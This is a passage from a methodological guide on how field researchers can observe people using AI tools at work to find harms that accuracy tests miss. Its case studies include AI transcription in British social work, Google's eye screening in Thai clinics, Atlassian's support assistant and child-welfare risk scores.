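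| Software that ranks job applicants | Employer | Recruiter | Applicant | Mostly the rejected applicant |
| Homework tutor supplied by a school | School or school district | Pupil, and the teacher who reads the results | Pupil | Pupil |
| Free general chatbot | Nobody | Anyone who opens it | The user and the people they ask about | The user and those people |

These entries describe typical cases. A real map lists names and job titles, often with several people in one cell. Researchers should also record whether each person could notice an error and whether they could refuse the system. A social worker who remembers the visit can notice a false sentence, and in Dumfries and Galloway can choose not to use the tool. A judge who reads the note can neither notice the error nor refuse the tool. A parent would spot the false sentence at once, but only if someone showed them the note. People like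 that parent are especially worth finding, because an hour spent going through the document with them may reveal errors that weeks of watching the social worker would not.

### Who would pay for the repair

Product developers who discover an unmet need can easily interest their company in it, because the customer will pay to have it met. Magic Notes originally worked only with an internet signal, which was a nuisance in a rural council that covers 6,500 square kilometres. Staff can now record a visit offline and upload it later. Morgan, who had brought the tool to the council, called this "a great development".

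A parent may need something different. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning from Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE that some transcription tools delete the audio within 30 days by default. If a social worker's note contains something the parent never said, and the parent disputes it in a family court, there may be no recording to settle the matter. Lefley thinks it is unrealistic to expect vendors to change this voluntarily. That seems right, since their customer is the council rather than the parent, and the council has its own reasons to delete recordings of family life, including data protection and storage costs.

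Still, the buyer has some reason to care about the parent's problem. Lefley points out that without the audio, a dishonest parent can also dispute an accurate note, which is bad for the council. The vendor may not need to redesign anything, since, according to Morgan, a council can set how long recordings are kept. Dumfries and Galloway has a 90-day limit.

The commercial incentive to repair harms weakens but doesn't disappear, and it weakens more for some harms than for others. A misspelt name annoys the social worker who has to correct it, so the vendor will hear about it. A false sentence that reads well takes none of the social worker's time if they don't notice it. Observers should ask of every harm they find whether repairing it would also save the buyer or the user some trouble. If it would not, the developer has no commercial reason to repair it, and the team will need to find somebody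 else who can insist, such as a regulator or a court.

### Grudin's argument about extra work

Long before generative AI, Jonathan Grudin described a version of this problem in *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (1988). He argued that software for computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) kept disappointing the companies that invested in it partly because the people who benefited from it were not the people who had to do extra work to support it. For example, an automatic meeting scheduler helps the manager who calls the meeting, but it can find a free hour only if everyone else keeps an electronic calendar up to date. The scheduler fails because they get little in return for doing so and don't bother.

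Grudin also explained why companies kept making the mistake. Managers can easily imagine how a program would help people like themselves, but are much worse at imagining the work it creates for others. Companies also learn little when cooperative software fails, because it is hard to evaluate.

In these cases, the people who were worse off could make the software fail by neglecting it. Grudin's follow-up, *Groupware and Social Dynamics* (1994), describes large systems for which this is harder, because senior managers who expect such a system to change the organisation will redesign jobs, train staff and work around individuals who refuse to use it. The system may still fail despite these efforts.

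Social workers have mostly kept using AI transcription. The 1988 argument implies that they would quietly go back to their notebooks, because the council gets faster paperwork while they get the extra job of checking what the tool wrote.

### AI transcription in British social work

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, ran the *Transcribing trust* project to learn why councils adopt these tools, how social workers use them and how councils evaluate them. Its researchers interviewed people at 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, and its report, *Scribe and Prejudice*, came out on 12 February 2026. Press accounts say the researchers interviewed 39 social workers. Oliver Bruff, whom the press names as one of the report's two co-authors, told the CELCIS webinar that there were 39 interviews in total, mostly with social workers. He said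 the researchers also spoke to managers who buy or evaluate the tools and to outside experts.

Councils have good reasons to want transcription. Morgan's staff in children's services worked an average of nine unpaid hours a week and spent about a third of their time on administration. He had no budget for more administrators. A demonstration of Magic Notes, he said, "blew me away". Morgan resembles the manager Grudin describes, who sees at once what a program would do for people like himself, although Morgan then had procurement, computing and data-protection staff look at it too. Imogen Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article about the institute's findings, writes that 85 local authorities were using the same transcription tool in 2025.

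Social workers were enthusiastic as well. One had halved the time spent on documents, though another saved only two or three minutes here and there. Some were finishing at five o'clock for the first time in years. Others said they listened better without a laptop in front of them, and neurodivergent staff found the work more manageable. One used the time saved to message children and ask how school had gone. Anyone looking for harms should record these benefits too, because withdrawing the tool would be a loss to the children as well as the staff.

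In the most alarming error, one social worker's tool produced a record indicating that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned any. The worker noticed the sentence and removed it before the note went into the council's system, a detail that some retellings leave out. The incident shows that the tool can produce such errors, but it does not show whether they have harmed people in care.

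Other errors did get into the files. One interviewee described a child's file that contained wrong names, or somebody talking about their cat, because a colleague had not proofread the note. Bruff described documents that mentioned the weather or the family's pets when what mattered was that the parents' arguments were distressing a child. Some social workers found the AI's prose too formal, and one called the way it referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it. The institute also heard of mistakes with accents and dialects, according to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company concerned with legal rights in social care.

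Bruff said that no interviewee reported filing an AI error of their own, but that they had seen errors in their colleagues' work. Interviews can collect only the errors people know about, and a social worker who knows about an error corrects it, so the errors that reach the file are the ones the author missed. An observer who heard the conversation and then read the finished note could find some of them, and so could the person the note describes.

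Social workers varied widely in how carefully they checked the notes. Some went through every line and saved no time, while others spent two minutes looking for glaring mistakes and then pasted the text into the system. According to CASCAIDr's summary, some staff and managers saw "loads and loads of risks", and others thought the main danger was forgetting to press record. The council's assurance that a human checks all the notes therefore means very little until somebody observes how staff check them.

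Councils' own evaluations measured hours saved, assessments completed, visits per worker and the length of waiting lists, but mostly did not look for harms. One manager wanted to test whether social workers could go from one home visit a day to two. Managers also spoke of pressure to show a return on investment, which Bruff found understandable, since councils had bought the tools because they were short of staff and money. A few councils with better-resourced digital teams did involve people who had grown up in care.

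The British government has used the same kind of figures. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), a press release for the first national guidance on AI in social care, cites a pilot in Swindon where an AI tool cut administrative time by 63 percent. It also counts as a gain that the average assessment conversation fell from 90 minutes to 30. The shorter conversation clearly saves the council time, but for the person being assessed it might mean less repetition or less chance to be heard. The press release has no figures from the people assessed to show which.

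The institute's study did not interview people in care about the tools either. It planned to work with social workers, technology leads and managers, which was reasonable for a study of how staff use and evaluate a tool. But its evidence on families therefore comes from staff. Social workers told the researchers that families raised few objections, and Morgan says the same of Dumfries and Galloway, but a family that dislikes the recording may well not say so to the person assessing them. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the institute did recommend that an advisory board of people with experience of care help to shape professional rules on AI.

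Later work has often continued to draw on buyers and suppliers. SCIE's government-funded *Emerging AI Issues and Trends in Adult Social Care Insights Report* (2026) is based on discussions with technology suppliers, sector partners and council staff. In healthcare, the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* (2026) reports a review which concluded that patients' experiences were "poorly considered".

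### Why the tool succeeds anyway

Grudin's prediction failed because the social worker both does the extra work and gets the benefit. They have to check the note but no longer have to write it, and can save more effort by checking less. The person the note is about then suffers the consequences of a poor check. That person doesn't operate the software, so they can't make it fail by not using it, as office workers did with the meeting scheduler. They can ask the social worker not to record, but that is harder than neglecting a calendar. The tool is a success by Grudin's standard because people use it willingly, which is why its errors can continue.

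The disparity Grudin described may still return if managers take the saved time for themselves. Bruff said that in one council that had adopted transcription to clear a backlog, social workers saw many more people and still worked long hours. Some junior managers set weekly quotas for how many people each worker had to see now that they had the tool. *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (Eichler, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Worcestershire County Council was consulting on removing 22 full-time social care posts while an AI tool took on administrative work. Its deputy leader said the aim was to transform services, not to remove staff.

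Here the social worker does the checking and the council gets the benefit. Grudin's office workers would have stopped using the software, but a social worker with twice the cases can hardly go back to typing and is more likely to skim the tool's output. This is a guess, since no study has yet followed a council through such a change, but it suggests choosing at least one site where managers have raised targets since the tool arrived and one where they have not.

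### When the deployer chooses the risks

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation deliberately took the buyer's view in the pilot described in its *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. Specialist testing firms examined generative AI applications for the organisations that deploy them, and the foundation published 17 case studies. Each deployer first "defined the risks that mattered most to them", and the testers tested for a subset of those risks.

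Letting the deployer choose the risks to test has advantages. A hospital knows better than an outside tester which mistakes in a medical summary would matter, and a deployer that chose the risks is likely to take an interest in the results. Several deployers also chose to test for harms to other people. Changi General Hospital worried that its summaries would get facts wrong or recommend the wrong follow-up for individual patients. MIND Interview, whose software screens job candidates, had its results compared by sex and race. The foundation notes that bias is a key consideration in recruitment law in many countries, so biased results were also a risk to the company.

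Other choices kept closer to the deployer's own interests. The bank Standard Chartered had an application that drafts emails from its wealth managers to their clients. The bank worried about breaking the rules on investment advice, and the testers measured how consistent the drafts were and how often they contained false or contradictory statements. These tests are sensible, and the rules protect clients too, but the tests would not detect harm to a client who misreads an accurate email and makes a bad investment. Changi Airport measured how often its assistant refused questions it should have answered, which is the kind of unmet customer need Leonard and Rayport had in mind.

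The foundation's test design involves choosing the risks, the metrics, the data and the evaluator, and the deployer chooses the risks first. Councils testing transcription this way would probably choose accuracy and perhaps data leaks, but they might not consider whether a parent can challenge a note. A field team can keep the deployer's list of risks and ask for two more, one from users and one from affected people, before it decides what to look for. Items that appear on only one of the three lists are a good place to start.

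### Getting access without losing independence

The buyer usually has to let the researchers in, because it controls the offices, accounts and records, but it also has a stake in what they find. Before the first visit, the two sides should agree in writing who picks the participants, who sees drafts, and what happens if the findings are unwelcome. The buyer may correct facts, but it should not have a veto. Researchers should ask for the list of account holders and choose from it themselves, instead of accepting the volunteers a manager puts forward.

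If a vendor's system deletes audio after 30 or 90 days, a team that wants to compare notes with conversations must arrange early for the recordings to be kept, with the agreement of the people on them. An observer at a meeting of several agencies will also need early permission from each one. Some police forces do not allow AI transcription in meetings that their officers attend, and Morgan got the approval of the local agencies' chief officers because their staff were unsure whether they could take part.

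It helps to find some users without going through the buyer. Trade unions and professional associations can introduce workers whom the employer would not have picked, and charities can do the same for families. These groups have their own interests. Unison opposes the Worcestershire cuts, and any workers it introduced might be as unrepresentative as the council's enthusiasts. Using both routes would still reach more kinds of people than using only one.

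A University of Oxford study of AI note-taking in general practice comes closer to covering everyone involved than the Ada Lovelace Institute's study did. The researchers plan to observe doctors using the tools, interview patients and clinicians, and compare doctors' notes with AI-generated ones. The study still depends on practices agreeing to take part, and those that have had trouble with their tool may decline.

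### Consent after the employer has agreed

An employer can let researchers into the building, but it can't consent on behalf of the people inside. Researchers should ask each worker separately, away from any manager, and invite more people than they need so that the manager can't work out who refused.

The person in care has to decide about both the recording and the observer, and may have had little say over the recording. Morgan says staff in Dumfries and Galloway let people choose whether to be recorded during home visits. At meetings on council premises, staff only inform people, because the council has a legal basis for recording there as part of its public duties. Healthwatch England, a statutory body that represents patients, reports in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) that healthcare staff in England don't have to get patients to opt in to AI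 scribes, which transcribe medical appointments. Official guidance says staff should tell patients at the start. One patient told Healthwatch, "I had no idea it was even being used", and would have told the doctor less had they known.

Observers should therefore not treat the tool's presence as a sign that anyone has consented. Someone other than the social worker should ask the family whether the observer may be present, since the social worker's judgement can affect the family's future. Morgan noticed that in children's services it was parents or carers who refused the recording, and suspected that children were more likely to conform because of the imbalance of power. A child's silence is not agreement, so the observer has to watch for discomfort and be ready to leave.

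In a crisis there may be no time to ask for consent properly, and some people can't understand what they are agreeing to. Some social workers would not use a recording tool with a person who has paranoia or schizophrenia because it would distress them, and an observer taking notes could distress them too. Researchers should leave such visits out, but they should then state that they have no findings about these people, and speak to their advocates or relatives if they can.

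### Workers who criticise the tool

Social workers are fully responsible for the notes they sign, so an observer who watches one approve an AI summary in two minutes has collected evidence against that worker as well as evidence of a flaw in the system. If the employer can read the field notes, workers have good reason not to behave normally. The expected loss of 22 posts would add to the pressure, because criticising the tool may make a worker look like an obstacle to the savings, and using it badly may make them look easy to replace.

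Workers who love the tool also have a reason to keep quiet about mistakes. Parker fears that one much-publicised error could make the whole sector move away from transcription, and a social worker who has only just got their evenings back might not want to risk that.

The team should promise that field notes will not go to the employer, and should report findings across several sites so that nobody can recognise a team of six workers. It can't promise complete secrecy, because if an observer sees a false statement about suicide go into a child's file, the file has to be corrected, even if that affects the study. The simplest rule is to tell the worker straight away and let them correct it, and to tell anyone else only if the worker refuses or someone is in danger. Participants should hear this rule before they agree to take part, even though it will make some of them more careful while the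 observer is there.

### People the buyer cannot introduce

Dumfries and Galloway trained 1,100 social care staff to use Magic Notes, and 300 use it regularly. Morgan, who made the training compulsory and the use optional, attributes the gap to confidence. That may be right, but the other 800 include anyone who tried the tool and gave up, and they may know about faults that regular users have learned to live with. Account records will show who stopped, and a short conversation with ten of them would take little time. The records won't show what Bruff calls shadow adopters, who use tools like Microsoft Copilot outside any official scheme, so researchers will have to ask colleagues about them.

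Finding affected people takes longer, because nobody has a list of them. After patients told local Healthwatch offices that AI scribes were putting errors into their records, Healthwatch England followed up with a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026 and a public call for stories, according to Healthwatch Kingston's *What do patients think about the use of AI scribes at appointments?* (2026). The scribes had got drug names and diagnoses wrong (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*), and patients had often spotted the errors themselves (Guillaud, 2026, *La transcription automatique en ses limites*). Staff had missed these errors, whereas the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees had described errors that staff caught.

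A call for stories brings in only people who have read their record and noticed something wrong. To reach the others, a team can draw records at random and, with permission, review each one with the person it describes. It should sample more heavily from the cases where mistakes are most likely. Guillaud cites Charlotte Blease of Uppsala University, who expects more errors when several people take part in a consultation, when the patient has a complicated history, or when the patient speaks little English. Bruff adds noisy hospitals and large families who talk over one another.

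Surveys reach more people but are further from the harm. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) recruited carers in England through a survey panel and gave them a made-up account of a needs assessment. In one version the social worker took notes by hand, in another an AI tool took them and the social worker checked the summary, and in a third the AI tool took them and the account didn't mention a check. Carers rated the process much worse without a check. With one, they rated it better than handwritten notes on some points, such as whether the decision would rest on enough information, and worse on others, such as privacy and whether the process treated the person as more than a case. But they could only imagine the check, and someone who knew that it might last two minutes could well answer differently.

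A team can also involve a panel of people with lived experience, as the regulator Social Work England did when it commissioned the literature review in *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*. Such a panel can tell the team that it is asking the wrong questions, but a few people who are used to sitting on panels can't represent the families in the files.

### Free chatbots, parents and schools

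A free chatbot has no buyer like the council that buys Magic Notes. The company pays to run it and hopes to earn the money back from subscribers, advertisers or business customers. Users choose it themselves and can leave at any time, as Quicken's customers could, but the company loses no sale when one leaves. There is no employer to grant access to users, so researchers have to recruit them individually and ask each for consent, including consent to look at any chat records.

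The affected people are harder to reach than in social work. Suppose someone pastes a former partner's messages into a chatbot and asks whether the partner is abusive. The answer may matter a great deal to the former partner, but researchers can't contact them without exposing the user. They can only recruit affected people separately, for example by looking for people who have received a letter, complaint or break-up message written with a chatbot.

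When a parent buys an AI tutor or companion for a child, the parent lives with the child and will probably be in the room during observation. Both should agree to the study, after being told what the observer would have to pass on. The observer should then spend some time with the child while the parent is nearby but out of earshot. The parent's and child's interests can conflict over the product itself, since a parent may gladly pay for reports on what the child says to the companion, and the child may experience those reports as harm.

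A school separates the roles further. The district or the head chooses the product, a teacher sets the work, and the pupil may be unable to refuse to use it without losing marks. Teachers who like the product are the most likely to invite an observer, so a team should ask to see a class whose teacher does not like it. The team should also observe a few pupils doing homework at home, where a parent who did not choose the product may be trying to explain its answers.

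## Observing people who use AI at work

Once a buyer has let the team in and the workers have agreed, the observers need to know what to watch and what to write down. Google researchers faced this question in Thailand, where they watched nurses use an AI system that screens for eye disease. Their 2020 study is now old, but few studies show as clearly what observers can add to accuracy tests.

### Eye screening in eleven Thai clinics

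Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand had around 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses in local clinics photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the answer could take up to ten weeks. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found that most nurses felt able to spot the disease but did not know how to judge its severity.

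Google's system was meant to give a result in under ten minutes, and it had done well in earlier tests. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier results on stored photographs from Thailand, where the system caught 96.9 percent of cases of moderate or worse disease and correctly cleared 95.6 percent of the rest.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), a post on Google's blog, describes researchers' regular visits over eight months to 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. The researchers interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients. A parallel study measured the system's accuracy on patients who had agreed to take part.

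When the system worked, it saved time. Emma Beede, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. But the system had learned from high-quality scans, and Google had designed it to reject any photograph below a certain quality. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the pictures. Each rejection meant the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily leave work. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no disease in a rejected picture and thought the trip was pointless. They sometimes lost time retaking or editing the picture.

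Slow internet connections also delayed uploads in several clinics. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

A figure like 96.9 percent measures how well the system grades photographs, but none of these problems came from incorrect grades. Google could have counted the rejected photographs from its own servers without visiting anyone, but it would not have learned why the pictures were dark or how a rejection affected the patient.

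While the study was still running, the researchers stopped automatically referring every patient whose photograph was rejected. They had eye specialists review the photograph and the patient's medical records first. Beede writes that this spared patients unnecessary travel, missed work and worry, but she gives no figures. The team also considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adjusting the model to handle imperfect photographs.

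### Eye screening since then

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients whom the system screened at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system caught 91.4 percent of sight-threatening cases, while retina specialists who checked the same pictures caught 84.8 percent. The two did equally well at clearing healthy patients. So the laboratory tests had predicted the system's accuracy fairly well, and the problems came from what happened around it.

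Yuan and Lee (2022), commenting on that study in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, pointed out that the benefits to care were "implied but unproven". One supposed benefit was that patients who got a result on the spot would be more likely to see a specialist. A later trial in Tanzania provided some evidence for this. It covered 2,378 people at 24 hospitals, according to *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026), an announcement by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Among people whose disease called for a referral, 35.9 percent of those who had AI-supported screening saw a specialist within eight weeks, compared with 18.2 percent of those who had standard screening. This is a large improvement, but nearly two thirds of the AI-supported group still had not seen a specialist by then.

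Rejected photographs have remained a problem. Google's system later screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where Brant and colleagues checked a random sample of 4,537 photographs from 45 sites. The system caught 97.0 percent of severe cases among the photographs it could grade, and the severe cases it underrated were still referred. It could not grade 20.9 percent of the photographs, compared with 13.1 percent for human graders. Its rejection rate was this high even though the photography was probably more careful than in the Thai clinics, since the Indian sites took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops to widen the pupil if all of them failed. People over 60 were about twice as likely as younger people to have an ungradable photograph.

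That share depends partly on the quality threshold. Brant and colleagues explain that Google set it high to protect grading accuracy, and that an institution could change it. A lower threshold would send fewer people on needless trips but probably lead to more wrong grades. The people sent on needless trips because of the high threshold are mostly old, and they appear in the statistics as ungradable rather than as harmed.

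Other countries and companies have had mixed results. Oman's health ministry reports that a national programme screened more than 43,000 people and cut waiting lists at specialist clinics by 87 percent (Subash, 2026, *Oman turns to AI to tackle diabetes-related blindness*). *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* found that several algorithms tested for India's public health service caught between 59.7 and 97.74 percent of cases, so a good result for one system is weak evidence about another. Google now licenses its model to partners in India and Thailand, and expects one of them, Perceptra, to support about a million screenings in Thailand over ten years.

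### How to run a visit

Two observers are enough for most workplaces, since a third would crowd a consulting room. One should be an experienced fieldworker. The other should know the job well enough to recognise a wrong output, as a nurse from a different clinic might, because an observer without that knowledge will miss most of the errors. Leonard and Rayport's expert on what the company can make can help analyse the notes and should go on some visits, but not all, because workers may be polite about a tool in front of the people who built it. At least one member of the team should not depend on the developer for a salary.

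A visit should last a whole shift where possible. An observer who arrived at one of the Thai clinics at eleven o'clock could have missed the two hours when the nurses screened ten people. Staying through the quiet hours also lets the observer see whether people check the output more carefully when they have time.

The team should also observe people more than once. *From Chaos to Innovation*, a case study by Johnson, Becker and colleagues (2026), argues that a single session gives a poor view of a product built on a language model, since the same user can have a different experience next time. *Key points for an ethnography of AI* (2024) suggests that when months of fieldwork are impossible, a few days can still be worthwhile if the observers are committed and have earned people's trust.

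For each output that the observers see somebody use, they should write down:

- the time, and the version of the product if the screen shows it
- what the person gave the system, and anything relevant that they left out
- the output itself, word for word or in a photograph with the names covered
- what the person did in the next few minutes, such as reading it, comparing it with another record, changing it or ignoring it
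- where the output went and who was going to read it
- the surroundings, including light, noise, interruptions, the connection and how many people were waiting

Observers should also record uneventful cases. If a clerk approves nine summaries without opening the original letters and opens the letter for the tenth, the nine unchecked approvals are the finding, but observers who write down only interesting moments will miss them. *Key points for an ethnography of AI* likewise asks researchers to pay attention to what is subtle, ambiguous or missing. Observers should record what happened separately from what they think it meant, because colleagues who read the notes later may explain it differently.

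### When to ask why

Leonard and Rayport's question, "Why are you doing that?", can change the behavior it is meant to explain. Someone who has just approved a summary without reading it will take the question as criticism and read the next one. So it is best to watch silently for the first part of a visit and hold questions until a natural pause, such as the gap between two patients. "What were you looking at there?" is safer than "Did you check that?", which reveals what the observer hopes to see.

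The observer should ask some questions at once, unless a patient or client is in the room. For example, a worker who deletes a sentence from an AI draft may not remember the reason an hour later.

In *Ethnographic Perspectives on AI Chatbots in Customer Support*, David Rheams (2024), a researcher at the software company Atlassian, describes staying in the background while the company's support engineers worked but encouraging them to explain their decisions aloud. He observed the engineers before interviewing them, which let him ask about what he had seen and notice when an engineer's account did not match what the engineer had done. People who explain every decision may think harder than usual about each one, so a team that wants to know how often people check AI output should also observe some work without commentary.

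### Following an output after it leaves the screen

The map that the team drew before recruiting anyone shows where outputs ought to go. To see where they really go, observers can pick a few during the visit, preferably at random rather than because they look wrong, and find out what happened to each. In the Thai clinics, a dark photograph led to a rejection, a referral and a journey to another clinic. At each step, the team should ask who received the output, whether they knew it came from an AI system, what they did because of it, and whether anyone could still correct it.

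In Tanzania, most of the patients referred to a specialist had not seen one eight weeks later. An observer who visited only the screening room would have missed this, because the visit would have ended with a referral, which looks like success.

When an AI system writes text, comparing its draft with the final version is an easy way to follow what happens to it. Atlassian's team did this with 100 customer support tickets. The comparison shows which words the writer kept, and the observer can then ask the writer about the words that were cut. It doesn't show how the reader understood the text, so the team also needs to speak to the reader in a few cases.

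### Five prompts for finding harm

Each of Leonard and Rayport's five kinds of information can become a question about harm, which an observer can keep on a card.

1. What do people use the system for that its makers did not plan? This takes the place of triggers of use. Atlassian built its assistant to summarise technical documents and draft replies, but some engineers also used it to translate. One from Brazil used it to see whether a Portuguese pun would survive in English. That was harmless, but a mistranslated instruction about a customer's data might not be, and the engineers were rating the assistant on the accuracy of its answers.
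2. What about this place differs from the conditions the system was built for? This takes the place of interactions with the user's environment. The light and the internet connections in the Thai clinics are the obvious example. In an office, the difference may be a client who speaks a dialect or a manager who has doubled the number of cases.
3. What do people do to get round the system? This takes the place of user customisation. When a Thai nurse edited a photograph that the system had rejected, she was probably trying to spare the patient a journey. Editing might also get a picture past a filter that was there to prevent a missed diagnosis, so an observer should find out what happens to such pictures.
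4. Who believes the output more than it deserves, and why? This takes the place of intangible attributes, because an AI system can give its users authority. Several Thai nurses hoped to use the system's results to prove their own readings to doctors who dismissed them. "They don't believe us," one told Beede and colleagues. The nurses had a fair grievance, but if the system wrongly cleared a patient, a nurse who suspected disease would find it even harder to get a hearing.
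5. What do people lose without complaining about it? This takes the place of unarticulated needs. A patient who takes a day off work to see a specialist, and learns that nothing is wrong, will probably feel relieved. They have no way to know that a better photograph would have saved them the trip.

The prompts overlap, and it doesn't matter much which one a finding belongs under. Their main use is to stop observers from looking only at the screen. A team should leave room in its notes for things that fit none of the five, because the prompts can narrow observers' attention, as a list of keywords can for a red-teamer.

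### A language-model assistant at Atlassian

Unlike the Thai system, which gave one kind of answer to one kind of picture, a language model answers whatever people type. Observers can't list its possible outputs in advance, so they have to watch what people do with them. Rheams's study, an early example of this kind of observation, ran from March to August 2023.

Atlassian gave 30 support engineers a prototype that they could ask questions in a private channel on Slack, a workplace messaging program. The prototype restated the question, listed its sources and drafted a reply, and the engineer marked the answer as accurate or not. The team tracked almost every click. Rheams and a colleague also recorded about 17 hours of observation and interviews on Zoom, where everyone at the company was used to working. Managers could not see the recordings, and engineers could leave the study without giving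 a reason.

In tickets where an engineer had used the assistant, AI-written text made up less than 20 percent of the reply. Engineers usually kept only a few phrases or bullet points, even from answers they had marked as correct and helpful. They took pride in their writing and wanted customers to hear their own voice. They never used the assistant's words in the greeting or in the part that restated the customer's problem. Someone who looked only at the ratings would have thought the engineers relied on the drafts far more than they did.

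Engineers with about two years at the company saved the most time. New hires saved much less, because they did not yet know enough to ask the right question and had to work harder to check the answer. They are also the least able to spot an error, so they are the people to observe when looking for harm.

The study provides little evidence about harm itself. Atlassian wanted to learn about efficiency, the engineers' happiness and what to build next. Nobody observed the customers, and Rheams doesn't report how many wrong answers reached them. Even if a reply keeps only one sentence from the assistant, that sentence can be wrong. The prototype could not hold a conversation, and assistants have improved a great deal since 2023, so people may well keep more of the text now. The method carries over more easily than the result. Rheams's team combined click records, a comparison of drafts with final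 replies, and observation, and each corrected a false impression that another might have left.

### Risk scores in child welfare

When people in an office make decisions together, an observer may need to look somewhere other than the screen. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months at a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest that served about 900 families and 1,300 children. They attended 55 meetings and interviewed 20 people. The agency used four algorithms every day to assess matters such as the effects of trauma, whether a foster placement would last, and the risk of sex trafficking.

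They concluded that relying too much on algorithms to serve the agency's procedures could damage caseworkers' ability to use their own judgement, and that the algorithms supported that judgement only when the procedures fully supported the algorithms. A later study, *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023), drew on two years of fieldwork at an agency where caseworkers had to collect information about families and feed it to the algorithms. When the algorithms worked badly, decisions became inconsistent, and caseworkers had to put things right, which Saxena and Guha call repair work, on top of their normal work and under the same deadlines.

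Repair work is a harm that developers would struggle to find without observing people at work, because nobody logs it and managers see only that the decision got made. These studies do not show how often it happens elsewhere, or whether children fared worse because of it. One tool in the later study, a simple one that prompted caseworkers to think about trauma, led to better outcomes for families, but the agency had to invest heavily to get people to use it properly.

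Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, faced a different kind of fault. They answer a child abuse and neglect hotline and decide which reports the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a program has shown them a score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child will end up in care is high enough, the program labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

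The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding the program wrong inputs, which made some of the scores it showed too high and others too low. The county made this public, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* whether workers had followed the wrong scores. Using records up to December 2017, they compared the score on the screen with the score the program should have shown.

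When a case was labelled mandatory, call workers requested an investigation 66 percent of the time, or 57 percent if the label was a mistake. The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, call workers requested investigations for almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and around 30 percent of the others. When social workers visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15 percent of the second, so the call workers' concern about the first group was usually justified.

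As with the chatbots' advice on symptoms, an observer would have had trouble finding this, because nobody in the call centre knew which numbers were wrong. Records could settle that once somebody had recalculated the scores, but they could not show how the workers managed it. After talking to the county's staff, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers benefited from still having access to the original records and from having learned the job before the program was introduced. Saxena and Guha cite interviews by Kawakami and colleagues in which call workers said they knew little about the program, found it unreliable, and had even made a game of working out how it behaved.

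The result doesn't prove that a human check makes a wrong score harmless. Workers still investigated more than half of the families with a mistaken mandatory label. It's unclear how many of those investigations the label caused. Many of the errors were small, so some of these families were probably just under the threshold, and workers might have investigated them anyway. The result also might not hold in an office where people can't see the original records. By 2022, Los Angeles County, Illinois and Oregon had abandoned similar programs. Saxena and Guha attribute this to racial bias and worse outcomes for families.

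Field observation and records analysis suit different stages of the same investigation. Observers can learn that workers distrust a score and what they look at instead. If the organisation keeps the scores and the decisions, a records analysis can then test whether workers distrust the score in the cases where it is wrong.

### People behave differently when someone watches

The best-known objection to field observation is the Hawthorne effect, named after the Hawthorne Works, a Western Electric factory near Chicago where researchers in the 1920s and 1930s studied how conditions such as lighting affected output. According to the story that grew out of these studies, workers did better simply because someone was studying them.

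McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne reviewed the evidence on the Hawthorne effect in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* in 2014. They found 19 studies designed to measure it, nearly all in health research. Most reported some change in behaviour, but the studies differed so much, and had so many likely biases, that the reviewers could not say how large the effect is or when it occurs. They concluded that taking part in research does change what people do, but that a single "Hawthorne effect" is too crude an idea to explain how.

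The effect can be large in particular settings. Srigley and colleagues, also in 2014, used electronic counters on soap and hand-rub dispensers in a Canadian hospital. Staff used the dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. Checking an AI summary is similar in that everyone knows they are supposed to do it, it takes time, and normally no one can tell whether they did.

Observers will therefore tend to see more checking than usual. If people approve summaries unread in front of a visitor, they very probably do so on other days too, but if they read each one carefully, the team learns much less about what they usually do. Being observed affects some findings more than others. The Thai nurses may have taken more care with their photographs because Google's researchers were there, but that would not have made the internet faster.

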